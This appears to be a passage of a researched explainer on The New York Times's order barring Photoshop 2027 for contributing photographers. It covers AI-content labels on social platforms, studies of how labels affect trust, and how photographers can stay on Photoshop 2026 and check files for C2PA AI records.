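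Those examples don't include removing sensor dust, but it is surely minor by comparison. A beauty filter, however, would break the Times's rules in any news portrait, so Meta's exemption doesn't show what a contributing photographer may do.

Under the new rule, Instagram stops recommending an unlabelled picture to people who don't follow the account, and repeat offenders can lose recommendations for everything they post. Meta says creators can disclose that they used AI or "request a review if they think we made a mistake" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Instagram admits that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, says wider enforcement could bring more false positives.

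If Instagram wrongly flags a genuine news picture, the photographer can make it eligible for recommendations again by adding an AI label, but the label would be misleading. A review could take a few days, according to one estimate that KBY Technologies relays, and by then the news may be old. Instagram promises not to penalise posts for having a label, which makes adding one even more tempting.

Meta has also added a warning that Instagram shows users before they publish if it detects signs of AI. Tapping the warning shows the signals and sometimes the tool that added them. Instagram can also add the label automatically. A photographer may therefore learn about an AI record before followers see the post, but the Times may already have the file by then.

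Instagram's new "camera capture" label won't help press photographers much yet. It covers only pictures taken with Instagram's own camera, so a photograph from a professional camera can't get it. Instagram warns that a post without the label isn't necessarily AI, but some people will probably assume it is.

### Google Photos, LinkedIn and TikTok

Google shows more of the record in its Google Photos app, but people have to look for it under "How this was made" in a photograph's "About" panel. Google names the company that signed the information and warns that Content Credentials don't show whether a photograph is "real or fake".

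LinkedIn puts a small badge on some pictures. Clicking it shows where the picture came from, who created it and whether anyone used AI to generate or edit it, according to *LinkedIn Content Credentials*, a blog post by the consultancy GDPRLocal. The table compares what people see on each service when the service reads a record correctly.

| Service and picture | Notice | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
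| Meta's apps, generated picture | "AI info" or "AI Content" | On the post |
| Meta's apps, edited picture | "AI info" | In the post's menu |
| Google Photos, generative edit | "Edited with AI tools" | In the "About" panel |
| Google Photos, edit of unknown kind | "May have been edited by AI tools" | In the "About" panel |
| Google Photos, ordinary edit | "Edited with non-AI tools" | In the "About" panel |
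| LinkedIn, picture with Content Credentials | A badge | On the picture, with details after a click |

The label "Edited with AI tools" is equally accurate for a photograph with a repaired dust spot and one with a generated bystander.

The less certain notice, "May have been edited by AI tools," may be a bigger problem for honest photographers. Google shows it when another company's app has recorded an edit without indicating whether it involved AI. A photographer who darkened a sky by hand in such an app could come under suspicion because the app's developer left a field empty.

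Google Photos can also fail to read a valid record. It supports versions 2.1 and 2.2 of the C2PA standard, but the current version is 2.4. It also can't read records stored separately from the picture. For photographs from programs without C2PA, Google may show an "AI info" section based on IPTC metadata, an older format for describing news pictures. Google's *Learn about information stored on your photos* cautions that people can modify this metadata.

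A Google spokesperson told PetaPixel that Meta would detect the metadata in pictures edited with AI in Google Photos and label them "AI info" (*Google Photos to Show When an Image Was Edited With AI*, 2024). A freelancer who avoids Photoshop 2027 but uses AI in Google Photos to tidy a picture on a phone could therefore get the same label.

LinkedIn's badge can help photographers by crediting them, but it can also reveal an AI edit. When Adobe promoted the feature in October 2025, Digital Camera World's *New LinkedIn feature helps you prove authorship of your photographs* presented it as a way for photographers to keep their names attached to their work.

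A mistaken AI label can hurt someone whose living depends on being believed. Nikolai Savic, who makes cooking videos for five million followers on TikTok, said the platform had labelled some of them AI-generated although he had painstakingly edited them himself. Entrepreneur quotes him as saying, "This hurt my reputation so much." That is one person's account, and it doesn't separate the label's effect from suspicions his followers already had.

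### What labels do to belief

The best evidence on accurate material with an AI label comes from research on headlines. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two online experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers preregistered both, fixing their plans before collecting the data. They varied whether a headline was true, whether a person or an AI had written it, and whether it had a label.

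People rated headlines labeled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling a headline false, so people did not equate "AI-generated" with "untrue". They reacted mainly because they assumed AI had written the whole headline without human supervision.

People who made the same assumption about a retouched photograph of a flood would think that a computer had invented the flood.

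*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg et al., 2025) reports two preregistered experiments that tested labels on images, with 7,579 American participants in total. Some labels described how the image was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claim that came with the image, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether people said they would engage with the post.

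All the images in that study were misleading and AI-generated, so a drop in belief was the desired result. The study shows that a short label can change what people believe about a picture, but not how much a label would reduce belief in an honest photograph. Altay and Gilardi tested honest material, but only text.

Feng, Ritchie, Blumenthal and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Adobe, showed 595 people in the United States and Britain pictures and videos with information about their origin and edits. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* reports that this information often made people doubt deceptive material, especially if it revealed that somebody had combined several pictures. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest material, because they confused the reliability of the information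 with the reliability of the material itself.

An honest news photograph can easily end up with such a record, for instance after a picture desk resizes it.

Labels may affect what people think more than what they do. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed each of 911 participants one of ten label designs or no label. The labels made people more likely to think that AI had generated or edited a post, but didn't significantly change their willingness to like, comment on or share it. An editor who looked only at clicks and shares could miss a loss of trust.

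### "Edited" and "generated"

In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?*, Epstein, Fang, Arechar and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries which labels fitted different kinds of content. Participants associated "AI generated" with how content was made, whether or not it was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content.

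"AI generated" is a reasonable label for a picture that a model produced, but not for a photograph with a small repair. "Manipulated" would also be an unfair label for a photograph with dust repaired, because it suggests an attempt to deceive.

"Edited with AI" is more accurate for the repaired photograph, but it is uncertain whether readers find it much less damaging. None of these experiments compared "edited" with "generated" on a genuine news picture after a harmless repair. Altay and Gilardi's explanation gives some reason for optimism, since "edited" implies that there was an original to edit. But readers know that news photographers aren't supposed to change their pictures, so the word could sound like an admission that the photographer did.

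### Would readers trust a Times photograph less?

In *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, Toff and Simon (2025) showed AI-generated articles to 1,483 Americans and told some of them that AI had written the text. Those people found the news less trustworthy, even though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The loss of trust was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism.

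That should worry the Times, whose subscribers probably include many such people. But Toff and Simon tested articles that AI had actually written, and their participants were not judging a newspaper they knew. A reader who has trusted the Times for years might give it the benefit of the doubt, or might feel more let down.

The effect could also be larger for photographs than for text. A headline can be true whoever or whatever wrote it, and readers can check it against other reports. But a news photograph is evidence largely because a camera recorded light from the scene. If a label makes people think a model generated the picture, they lose their main reason for believing it, and an accurate caption can't fully make up for that.

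The effect may be smaller on Instagram than in experiments, where participants usually see the label clearly. Instagram is supposed to hide the notice for an edited photograph in a menu, and people scrolling through a feed ignore a great deal. Taken together, the studies suggest that a prominent "AI-generated" label would probably make people less likely to believe a real Times photograph, but they give no reliable estimate of how much. They also suggest that a notice in a menu would have a much smaller effect.

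If people often see AI labels on pictures they know are real, they may stop paying attention to the labels, even on invented pictures of a war or an election.

### The case for telling readers anyway

Many readers want newsrooms to disclose their use of AI, even if disclosure lowers trust. In 2024 Trusting News, an American project that helps journalists earn public trust, surveyed more than 6,000 people through partner newsrooms. About 94 per cent wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI. People who answer a newsroom's survey are likely to care more about journalism than most, so the figure for the general public may well be lower.

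In a broader survey, support for disclosure varied with what AI did. Fletcher and Nielsen (2024), in *What does the public in six countries think of generative AI in news?*, asked which uses of AI news organisations should disclose. Of the respondents, 47 per cent wanted disclosure when AI wrote the text of an article, and 32 per cent when it corrected spelling and grammar. Only 5 per cent said that none of the listed uses needed disclosure.

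Correcting spelling is perhaps the closest thing in writing to removing sensor dust. If the comparison holds, around a third of readers would want to know that dust had been removed. The share could be higher, because a photograph is supposed to show what the camera recorded.

Keeping quiet about AI use also carries a risk. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on people and organisations that used AI in their work, including professors, analysts and investment funds. Those who disclosed it were trusted less than those who said nothing, but those exposed by somebody else were trusted least.

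The Times has a strong reason to tell readers when a photograph carries an AI record. Anyone with a suitable app can read the record, and if a reader found it before the newspaper disclosed it, even a harmless dust repair could look like something the Times had tried to hide. The paper's own rule avoids that risk by requiring it to disclose any use of AI.

However, the wish for disclosure doesn't justify a vague or exaggerated label. In Toff and Simon's experiment, the loss of trust largely disappeared when the article listed the sources used to generate it. Nobody has shown that this works for photographs, but unlike "AI info," a note such as "the photographer used AI to remove a dust spot from the sky" would tell readers what changed.

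## How can a photographer follow the rule and check a file?

A contributing photographer can obey the Times's order by editing in Photoshop 2026, but should also avoid that version's generative tools and check each finished file before sending it.

### Getting the right version

A photographer can find Photoshop's version number under Photoshop > About Photoshop on a Mac or Help > About Photoshop on Windows. The Times allows version numbers beginning with 27 but not 28. The Creative Cloud app, which installs and updates Adobe's programs, is a less reliable place to check the version. In the forum thread *Photoshop not showing the 27.0 version* (2025), a user's Creative Cloud app listed 27.0 as installed while Photoshop itself still showed 26.11.1.

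By default, installing a new yearly version removes the old one. Adobe's *Install older versions of Creative Cloud apps* explains how to keep it:

1. Open the Creative Cloud app, select the Account icon and choose Preferences.
2. In the Apps tab, turn on Auto-update.
3. Select "Advanced options" for Photoshop.
4. Untick "Remove older versions" and select Done.

This option appears only when automatic updates are on, so Photoshop 2027 may install itself. Having it installed doesn't break the order, which covers only what photographers use on assignments. But with both versions on the computer, double-clicking a picture may open it in Photoshop 2027, so it is safer to start Photoshop 2026 and open the picture from there.

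If Photoshop 2026 has already gone, the photographer can reinstall it:

1. In the Creative Cloud app, open the Apps tab and select "Your apps".
2. Select the "More actions" icon for Photoshop, then "Other versions".
3. Find the highest number beginning with 27 and select Install.

Adobe suggests uninstalling the current version before installing the older one, and choosing Keep when asked about preferences, so that the user's settings carry over. A freelancer who needs Photoshop 2027 for other clients can keep it installed, but should then go through the older version's settings by hand.

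### How long Photoshop 2026 will last

Some versions of Photoshop 2026 have known security flaws. *Photoshop 2027*, a German-language guide to the Times's order (Januschewsky, 2026), reports that PetaPixel named version 27.0 as available when the order became public. In April, Adobe (2026) fixed a critical flaw in versions up to 27.4 that could let an attacker run code on the user's computer. Adobe knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but a photographer who installs 27.0 without updating it would still have it.

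The best choice is the long-term support (LTS) release, which Adobe keeps updating with security patches after newer versions come out. Adobe says the LTS release of Photoshop 2026 is 27.11.1. The last number goes up with each patch. The previous LTS release went from 26.11.1 to 26.11.8 in about a year, so photographers can expect several more patches.

Adobe's pages disagree about whether individual subscribers get security updates for the previous yearly version of Photoshop. The *Creative Cloud Support Policy* promises them help from customer service for that version but no security updates, while the Photoshop help pages promise both. The policy page is partly out of date, since it still lists 25.12 as Photoshop's long-term support (LTS) release. It also says that individual subscribers can use LTS releases of Photoshop, so 27.11.1 should get security patches whichever page is right.

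Adobe says it no longer fixes ordinary bugs in Photoshop 2026. If someone finds that Photoshop 2026 wrongly adds AI records, Adobe may fix the fault only in Photoshop 2027, which contributing photographers can't use for the Times.

Adobe names a new LTS release each year, usually around November, and offers installers for the current and previous yearly versions. If it keeps to this pattern, Photoshop 2026 will stop getting patches and disappear from the download list around November 2027. A copy already installed should keep working but would become steadily less secure.

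### Editing without generative tools

Photoshop has no single switch that turns off all generative AI, so photographers have to set each tool separately. A request for one had 158 votes on Adobe's forum in June 2026, according to a reply to *Photoshop forcing Content Credentials on ALL exports, regardless of AI usage* (ahweber, 2026). Adobe had said it would look into the idea, but its release notes for version 28.0 don't list such a switch.

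The most important setting is the Remove tool's mode, because Auto can use generative AI without the photographer selecting it. Adobe's *Replace distractions with Remove tool* lists the setting under the Mode menu, in the options bar above the picture. A news photographer should choose "Generative AI off" and check it again before each assignment. CreativePro advises against this setting and recommends Auto. That may be good advice for most users, but in a news picture a slightly clumsy repair is better than realistic detail invented by AI.

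Januschewsky warns that if a photographer drags the Crop tool's border beyond the edge of the picture, Photoshop may fill the new area with Generative Expand, depending on the settings. A reply in the forum thread *How to turn off Photoshop's "Generative AI feature"* (2024) recommends setting the tool's fill to transparent so any extra area stays empty. It also suggests hiding the Contextual Task Bar, a floating strip of shortcuts that includes generative ones.

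For sensor dust, the Clone Stamp is the safest choice because the photographer picks the source of the new pixels, though the healing brushes are quicker. A moderator on Adobe's forum suggested the non-generative Heal tool for small repairs in Lightroom, but *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* says this advice may not apply to Photoshop 2027. The Times's published rules don't mention dust, so a photographer should ask the picture editor before removing any.

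The photographer should keep the original camera file untouched and edit a copy. The original shows what the camera recorded, and the photographer can start again from it if something goes wrong.

It also helps to write down each edit. Secchi argues that a picture editor should be able to ask what a photographer changed and get a straight answer. Photoshop's History Log can list the commands used and save them in a text file, but an entry for the Remove tool may not show whether it used generative AI. A short note can fill that gap:

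> Photoshop 27.11.1. Cropped left edge. Brightened shadows with Curves. Removed one dust spot from the wall with Clone Stamp. Remove tool not used.

### Checking the exported file

Photographers should check the exported file they intend to send. A working file in Photoshop's own format may have different metadata, and a copy downloaded from the Times's website may have lost some. IPTC, which examines metadata in news sites' pictures, found that the delivery network Fastly served the 14 Times images in one sample. IPTC notes that such networks can strip metadata when they optimise images.

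On Adobe's Inspect web page, users can drop in a file to see its C2PA metadata. A photographer who doesn't want to upload an unpublished picture can use c2patool, a free program that runs on their own computer. Typing "c2patool" followed by the picture's filename prints the metadata as text. The anoni.net community also offers a checker that runs in a web browser and uses the same open-source C2PA software.

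| Result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No Content Credentials | The checker found no C2PA metadata | Send the picture with the editing note |
| Credentials without an AI entry | A camera or program recorded other information | Read the history, then send |
| "compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia", or a notice that AI modified the picture | The file has an AI record | Stop and tell the picture editor |
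| "trainedAlgorithmicMedia", or a notice that AI generated the picture | The file has an AI record that may describe the whole picture as generated | Stop and tell the picture editor |
| Invalid or broken credentials | The file may have changed after signing | Export again and check the new file |

If an AI record gives a time, the photographer can compare it with the editing notes to find the step responsible.

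These checkers read C2PA metadata, but a file can also have an AI entry in the older IPTC format, which some websites use for their labels. ExifTool, another free program, displays IPTC metadata, so a photographer can look for "Digital Source Type" there too.

A clean result doesn't prove that nobody used a generative tool. Photoshop has had bugs that left out records, and some generative edits may not trigger one. The photographer might also have used another company's AI program that doesn't support C2PA, or saved the picture in a program that discarded the record.

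Photographers can test their own setup on a picture they will never submit. They use Generative Fill on one copy and only Curves on another, export both in the format the Times receives, and check them. If the Generative Fill copy appears clean, either Photoshop isn't writing the record or the checker isn't finding it, so clean results from that setup mean very little. A successful test doesn't show that every other generative tool leaves a record.

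A file with no AI record doesn't prove that a picture follows the Times's rules. In Januschewsky's example, a photographer removes a drinks can from a pavement, and the file may get an AI record. If the photographer used the Clone Stamp instead, the file would probably have no such record, but the picture would still leave out a can that was there.

### When an AI record appears unexpectedly

Suppose the photographer of the street scene edits it in Photoshop 2026, as the Times allows, but forgets that the Remove tool is set to Auto. One stroke removes the dust spot from the brick wall. The repair looks perfect, but Inspect shows that generative AI modified the picture at 10:01, and the editing notes show that the photographer used the Remove tool then.

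The photographer should tell the picture editor immediately, even if the deadline is close. If the file has already gone to the Times, the editor may still be able to stop publication. The message need only say that the file has an AI record, that the Remove tool probably caused it, and that a new version is on the way. The photographer should keep the first file, because the picture desk may want to see what changed.

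Undoing the repair or deleting its layer may not be enough, because the AI record can remain in the file after the generated material is gone. ahweber complained that even a file containing only a newly drawn rectangle could get an AI record, and compared this to saying a ball is in a box after someone has taken it out.

Whether or not Photoshop should work that way, the remedy is to start again:

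1. Check the original camera file. It should have no AI record.
2. Open it as a new document in Photoshop 2026. Don't copy layers from the old document, since they may contain generated pixels.
3. Repeat the permitted cropping and toning.
4. Remove the dust with the Clone Stamp, if the picture editor allows it, or leave it in.
5. Export the picture under a new name and check it.
6. Send the new file with an explanation of what happened to the first one.

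The picture editor still has to decide whether the Times can use the new version. The ban on input in the May 2026 email, which Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* also quotes, could rule out even a clean version, though an editor might reasonably make an exception for a new edit made entirely from the camera file.

If the new file also has an AI record, the photographer should export the camera file without edits. If a record still appears, the cause is probably the software or its settings rather than the retouching. The photographer can send the unedited export to the picture desk as evidence and, if the editor agrees, finish the job in a different program.

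If the unedited export is clean, one of the edits must have caused the record. The photographer can look for that edit after the deadline, using a private picture. If the record stays in the file after the edit that caused it, the photographer doesn't need to test every edit separately. With eight edits, an export after the fourth shows whether the first edit to cause a record is among the first four or the last four, and two more exports will identify it.

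### Why not delete the record?

Many programs can delete the metadata, which is quicker than editing the picture again, but the generated bricks would still be on the wall. The file would still break the Times's ban on content "modified" by generative AI. A checker might find no sign of generative AI in either the stripped file or the new edit, but only the new edit uses nothing beyond what the camera recorded.

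Deleting the record also removes information the picture editor needs, such as the time of the AI edit and the model used. If the camera added signed metadata, deleting the record may remove that too, and it is some of the best evidence that the photograph is real. If someone later finds an earlier copy with the record attached, an honest mistake will look like an attempt to hide the edit.

Removing a file's AI record may also be illegal in mainland China. The labelling rules there forbid people to maliciously remove, alter, forge or conceal AI labels, according to *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction*. A photographer who removes a record because of embarrassment may not be acting maliciously, but would have to explain why.

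Deleting a record is easiest to justify when the record is false, like the one on ahweber's rectangle, because removing it makes the file more accurate. But a photographer who doesn't know what caused a record can't be sure it is false, and may have used a generative tool without noticing. If tests on the untouched camera file show that Photoshop added the record by mistake, the picture editor can decide what to do with the metadata and keep the original file as evidence.

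## Was barring a whole version a sound rule?

The Times's order was a reasonable emergency measure, mainly because contributing photographers can be certain whether they are obeying it. It is a weak safeguard by itself, since it leaves them with an older version that has some of the same problems.

A rule against generative tools works only if photographers can recognise those tools. The Remove tool's Auto mode may generate new pixels without the photographer's approval, and Enhance edge sounds like part of making a selection, so a contributor could break such a rule while trying to follow it. Brinsa, who supports the order, points out that nobody can see a photographer judge whether a tool is allowed, whereas anyone can check a version number in five seconds, on deadline, without understanding how the software works.

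A rule that needs constant attention will usually fail more often than one that needs a single check. Suppose a photographer makes 50 edits on an assignment and correctly judges whether each one is generative 99 per cent of the time. If mistakes are independent, the chance of making at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. These numbers are made up, and most edits are easier to judge than that.

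The picture desk can often check the version too. Photoshop normally writes its name and version number into a saved file's ordinary metadata, although some exports omit this information and anyone can delete it.

The order is also fairer to enforce. Secchi says it is hard to give a picture editor a straight answer when "the software makes a decision I didn't know I'd made". Punishing a photographer for that decision would be harsh, but a photographer who used version 28 could easily have known they were using it.

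Going back one version does little harm compared with publishing a false news picture. Photoshop 2026 can do all the cropping and toning that the Times allows, and the paper can lift the bar with one email.

Some evidence also suggests that routine retouching in the new release leaves an AI record. Barlark writes that the website DIY Photography found one after basic blemish removal in Photoshop 2027. But Barlark is machine-written satire, and its article doesn't name the tool. The tool matters because a record from the Spot Healing Brush would be much more worrying than one from the Remove tool in a generative mode, which would be unsurprising.

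### Photoshop 2026 has some of the same problems

Adobe added Auto mode to the Remove tool in Photoshop 26.0, released in October 2024, two yearly releases before the version the Times barred. PetaPixel's *Photoshop Now Automatically Removes All Those Pesky Distractions* (2024) described the automatic choice between technologies as a way to get the best result, and noted that users could turn generative AI off in the tool. To avoid Auto just by using an older version, contributors would have to go back to Photoshop 2024, which already had Generative Fill.

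Photoshop 2026 can also write AI records. Januschewsky therefore thinks going back to it only partly helps, because fewer of its tools can cause the problem, but a photographer who keeps using generative tools still has it.

Having fewer of these functions still helps, and the Times's ban on generative AI applies in every version. How much the order reduces the risk depends on whether Looram and Haner were worried about a new function, such as Relight, or an older one, such as the Remove tool's Auto mode. A contributor who took the order as approval of everything in Photoshop 2026 might become less careful. A sentence telling contributors to set the Remove tool to "Generative AI off" would have helped.

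### Later updates and the cost to freelancers

The order would still apply to an update that fixed the problem. The best defense of this is that an update could just as easily add another inconspicuous generative function, and photographers would have no good way to tell. It makes sense for the Times to examine an update before allowing it. But the paper could have said what it was waiting for, such as a complete list of generative functions or a single switch to turn them off, because a temporary order with no stated condition for ending it can easily last for years.

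Most of the inconvenience falls on freelancers, who have to maintain their own computers. Someone who photographs a protest for the Times on Monday and a hotel for an advertising client on Tuesday may have to use a different version of Photoshop for each job.

Contributors also give up improvements that have nothing to do with AI. Glyn Dewis, who criticizes Photoshop's turn towards AI, praises a recent adjustment called Glow as practical, well engineered and made for photographers, without needing a prompt. If Adobe adds a similar tool only to Photoshop 2027, contributors won't be able to use it for the Times.

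This burden is fairly small for now because one subscription covers both versions. Buying a new camera or learning another program would burden a freelancer much more. But the burden will grow as Photoshop 2026 gets older, which is another reason for the Times to set a condition or a date for reviewing the order.

### Protecting the newspaper or the picture

The Verge reports, in a passage that Slashdot quotes, that the order is mainly meant to keep AI records out of Times photographs. If so, it protects the paper's reputation more than its readers, because a generative edit that left no record would deceive readers just as much without causing the Times any visible trouble.

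The order keeps photographers from using the tools themselves, so it can prevent altered pictures as well as the metadata. If the Times had banned only the metadata, photographers could have obeyed by deleting it. Brinsa thinks the Times fears only "a record that says the wrong thing", not records in general, which fits its long support for metadata about a picture's history.

Januschewsky considers a press photograph with a record of AI use worthless to a newsroom, even if AI only removed chewing gum from the pavement. That is too strong, because the photographer can usually edit the camera file again without AI, though there may be no time on deadline.

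An Australian case shows why the picture matters more than the record. In early 2024, the broadcaster 9News Melbourne showed an altered image of Georgie Purcell, a member of Victoria's parliament. The broadcaster's news director, Hugh Nailon, blamed "automation by Photoshop" during resizing, according to The Verge Today. Adobe replied that such changes would have required human intervention and approval.

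The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and viewers had already seen the false picture before anyone argued about its cause. The mistake happened more than two years before Photoshop 2027 came out, so using an older version does not reliably prevent this kind of error.

### Reuters's 2015 order and other publishers

Reuters gave its freelancers a similar order in November 2015. A pictures editor told them by email to stop sending photographs processed from raw files, which store the sensor's measurements before the camera turns them into a finished picture. Reuters wanted only pictures the camera had originally saved as JPEGs, a compressed format, with minimal processing such as cropping and correcting levels. Photographers could still shoot raw files if they took JPEGs at the same time.

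In PetaPixel's *Reuters Issues a Worldwide Ban on RAW Photos* (2015), a Reuters spokesperson gave two reasons for the ban. The first was ethical. The spokesperson said that Reuters pictures had to reflect reality and that "our goal is not to artistically interpret the news". The second was that processing raw files slows the delivery of pictures to clients. The Baron, a news site about Reuters, emphasised the ethical reason in *Reuters bans raw photo formats* (2015) and said the barred formats offer more opportunities for manipulation.

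Raw files offer those opportunities because they contain more information. Engadget's *Reuters bans RAW photos in questionable bid for authenticity* (2015) compares their 12 to 16 bits with a JPEG's 8. Eight bits allow 256 levels of brightness in each colour, while 12 allow 4,096. A photographer can therefore brighten deep shadows in a raw file and find detail there, where the same change to a JPEG may produce ugly bands. The extra information helps photographers correct a misjudged exposure and also make a sky more dramatic.

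Many commentators doubted that Reuters' order would make pictures more honest. Speedlighter's *No RAW Please, We're Reuters* objected that a JPEG can be manipulated too, and every JPEG already reflects the camera's contrast, saturation and sharpening settings. DIYPhotography's *No RAW For You! Reuters Policy Change Bans RAW Photo Formats* noticed that some Canon and Nikon cameras offered a loophole because they could turn a raw file into a new JPEG themselves. Fstoppers' *Reuters' Ban on Raw Files Only Sort Of Makes Sense* found it unclear how Reuters could check where a JPEG had come from.

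The order may even have made deception harder to detect. The IEEE Signal Processing Society, a professional body for engineers, noted that specialists in image forensics usually find more evidence of manipulation in uncompressed images. If Reuters had asked for the raw file alongside the JPEG, it would have kept that evidence.

The University of Georgia's *Reuters Goes to All JPGs*, on a photojournalism teaching site, argued more broadly that a rule about technology can't restore an agency's trust in its contributors, because photographers can lie before they take a picture as easily as afterwards, for example by staging the scene.

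That criticism applies less to the Times. A raw file doesn't change a picture by itself, so Reuters was mostly trying to limit what photographers chose to do. The Times is trying to prevent mistakes by honest photographers, who have good reason to cooperate. Dishonest contributors can ignore either rule, but a warning about Photoshop 2027 helps honest ones much more than a ban on raw files does.

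The Reuters case shows that photographers can follow a technical rule without serving its purpose. A photographer could send an original JPEG after darkening it far too much, just as a contributor can use Photoshop 2026 and still submit a picture with invented bricks.

No other publisher has publicly issued a similar order about Photoshop 2027. According to Barlark, people commenting on Threads said other publishers and editors had warned them about the release, but it doesn't name those publishers or editors. Other newsrooms may have sent private warnings, or may think their existing bans on generative AI are enough.

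### What the alternatives would catch

The table compares the Times's order with other rules it could have chosen. They could also work alongside the order.

| Rule | Would catch or prevent | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bar on Photoshop 2027 | Use of functions new in that release | Generative tools in Photoshop 2026 and other programs |
| List of forbidden functions | Use of openly generative tools in any version | Tools with several modes, and new tools until someone updates the list |
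| Required "generative off" setting | Accidental generation by tools that have the setting | Tools without it, and photographers who forget to use it |
| Checking files on arrival | AI records from any program that follows the standard | Generative edits without a record, and false pictures made by hand |
| Asking for the camera original | Added, removed or moved content, whatever tool did it | Staged scenes, and small changes that an editor overlooks |
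| Cameras that sign their files | False claims about which camera took a picture, and changes to the signed file | Staged scenes, and whether a later edit was honest |
| Other editing software | Use of Photoshop's generative tools | Generative tools in the other program |

A list of forbidden functions would be hard to write because Adobe's FAQ doesn't name the tools that trigger an AI record. A poster on Adobe's forum, ahweber, asked, "What are all the tools, where are they?"

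A list of permitted tools, such as the Crop tool, Curves and the Clone Stamp, would be safer, because anything Adobe added later would stay off limits until the Times approved it. But the list could go out of date without anyone noticing, because Adobe can change a tool and keep its name. It did this in October 2024, when it added its Firefly models to the Remove tool.

Checking files on arrival deals with misleading records more directly than barring a version does. The Times already receives every file, and a program could read the metadata before an editor opens the picture. This would also catch a contributor who left the Remove tool set to Auto in Photoshop 2026, if Photoshop wrote the record.

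Someone determined to deceive the paper could get around such a check. In Brinsa's export test, every file carried the record except a BMP, an older format with nowhere to store it. Few photographers would file a BMP, but one could be converted to a JPEG, which would presumably have no record either. A false record would make an honest picture fail the check, so an editor should ask what happened before rejecting a picture.

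Of these rules, only asking for the camera original lets editors check the content of the finished picture. An editor who compares the two can see that a bystander was removed, even if the photographer used the Clone Stamp and left no AI record. But raw files are large, and comparing every picture would slow down a busy desk.

Random checks would take less work. If the Times compared one picture in ten with its original and spotted every alteration in those it compared, a photographer who altered 20 pictures would have an 88 per cent chance of being caught. An editor would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding an honest photographer's single accidental change. The Times could catch more alterations by always asking for the original when a file has an AI record.

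If cameras signed their files, an editor could check that nobody had changed the original since. The photojournalist Brian Palmer objected in 2025 that only very expensive cameras could do this, which limited its value for most of his colleagues. Requiring such a camera would be a heavy demand on freelancers. The signature also can't show whether later toning was fair, so the picture desk would still have to look at the edits.

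Switching to another editing program might suit some photographers. In *Make AI optional*, on Adobe's forum, theopolymorphos said that the spread of AI in Photoshop had led them to consider alternatives, although they liked moving their work between a Mac and an iPad. For the Times, requiring another program would help only if that program made its generative functions easier to recognise.

The Times would probably do best to keep the bar for now, tell contributors to turn off generative AI in the tools that allow it, scan every file, and request originals when something looks wrong. The scan would find many of the misleading records that the bar misses, and the originals would help editors find altered pictures that have no record.

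### The demand for an AI-free Photoshop

Photographers were asking Adobe to solve this problem long before the Times's order. In 2025, Palmer emailed its executives to ask for versions of Photoshop and Lightroom without generative AI, and then made the case publicly. His proposal, "Photoshop Neutral", would give professionals a tool to "edit images, not fabricate them", and teachers could use it to show students the skills and values of news photography.

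When people told Palmer that he was already using Photoshop's algorithms, he replied that photojournalists limit themselves to tools that resemble honest darkroom work, such as exposure, contrast and light cropping. He accepted that photographers could still choose whether to use generative tools, but asked how long that would last. The Times raised much the same worry the following year.

*After the NYT Photoshop ban, there's an obvious way for Adobe* (Foley, 2026), published by Creative Bloq two days after news of the order broke, called for a switch to turn generative AI off. A switch would be easier to provide than a separate program and more useful to freelancers, who could turn the AI off for a news assignment and back on for an advertisement.

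In 2024, Alexandru Costin, Adobe's vice president of generative AI, said that for customers to be successful "they need to embrace the tech". Shibu's *Adobe Says Creators 'Need to Embrace' AI* takes the remark from a Verge report, which said Adobe had no plans to offer versions without AI to artists who object to it. Costin's advice may be reasonable for an illustrator competing on speed, but Times contributors can't follow it if the paper forbids the tool.

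Adobe has been more open to a switch that turns off AI. In October 2024, an employee told users that the company was looking into adding one. On 27 August 2026, Srishti Bali, a community manager, confirmed to a user that Photoshop still had no global "AI Off" setting. Bali pointed to the feature request for one and said that some tools also work without generative AI, so users could choose not to use it there. Adobe has not publicly answered the renewed calls for a switch since the Times's order.

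Some experienced users think the existing settings are enough. In July 2025, D Fosse wrote in *Adobe should make opt-out to all of gen ai feature for users* (2024) that every tool with optional generative AI had a simple way to disable it, and that the tools that always use it were easy to avoid. That may well be true for someone who knows Photoshop as well as Fosse does, but a photographer who mistakes Enhance edge for a selection tool won't know to avoid it.

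According to a reply in *Is there a big switch to turn off AI in Photoshop?*, the nearest thing to a switch may be the prompt to accept Adobe's generative AI terms, which appears when someone first uses a Firefly feature. Refusing would presumably keep those features from running. But many freelancers will have accepted the terms long ago for work with other clients, and a one-time choice is a poor substitute for a setting they can change before each assignment.

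By August 2024, users of Acrobat, Adobe's PDF software, could turn off generative AI by unticking one box in the preferences. Photoshop has many more generative functions, and blocking the internet connection wouldn't disable them all because some now run on the photographer's own computer. Adobe would have to connect every one to a similar switch and show clearly when the switch was off.

The transparency laws require Adobe to record significant generative edits, but they don't require Photoshop to offer generative tools to people who have chosen to work without them.
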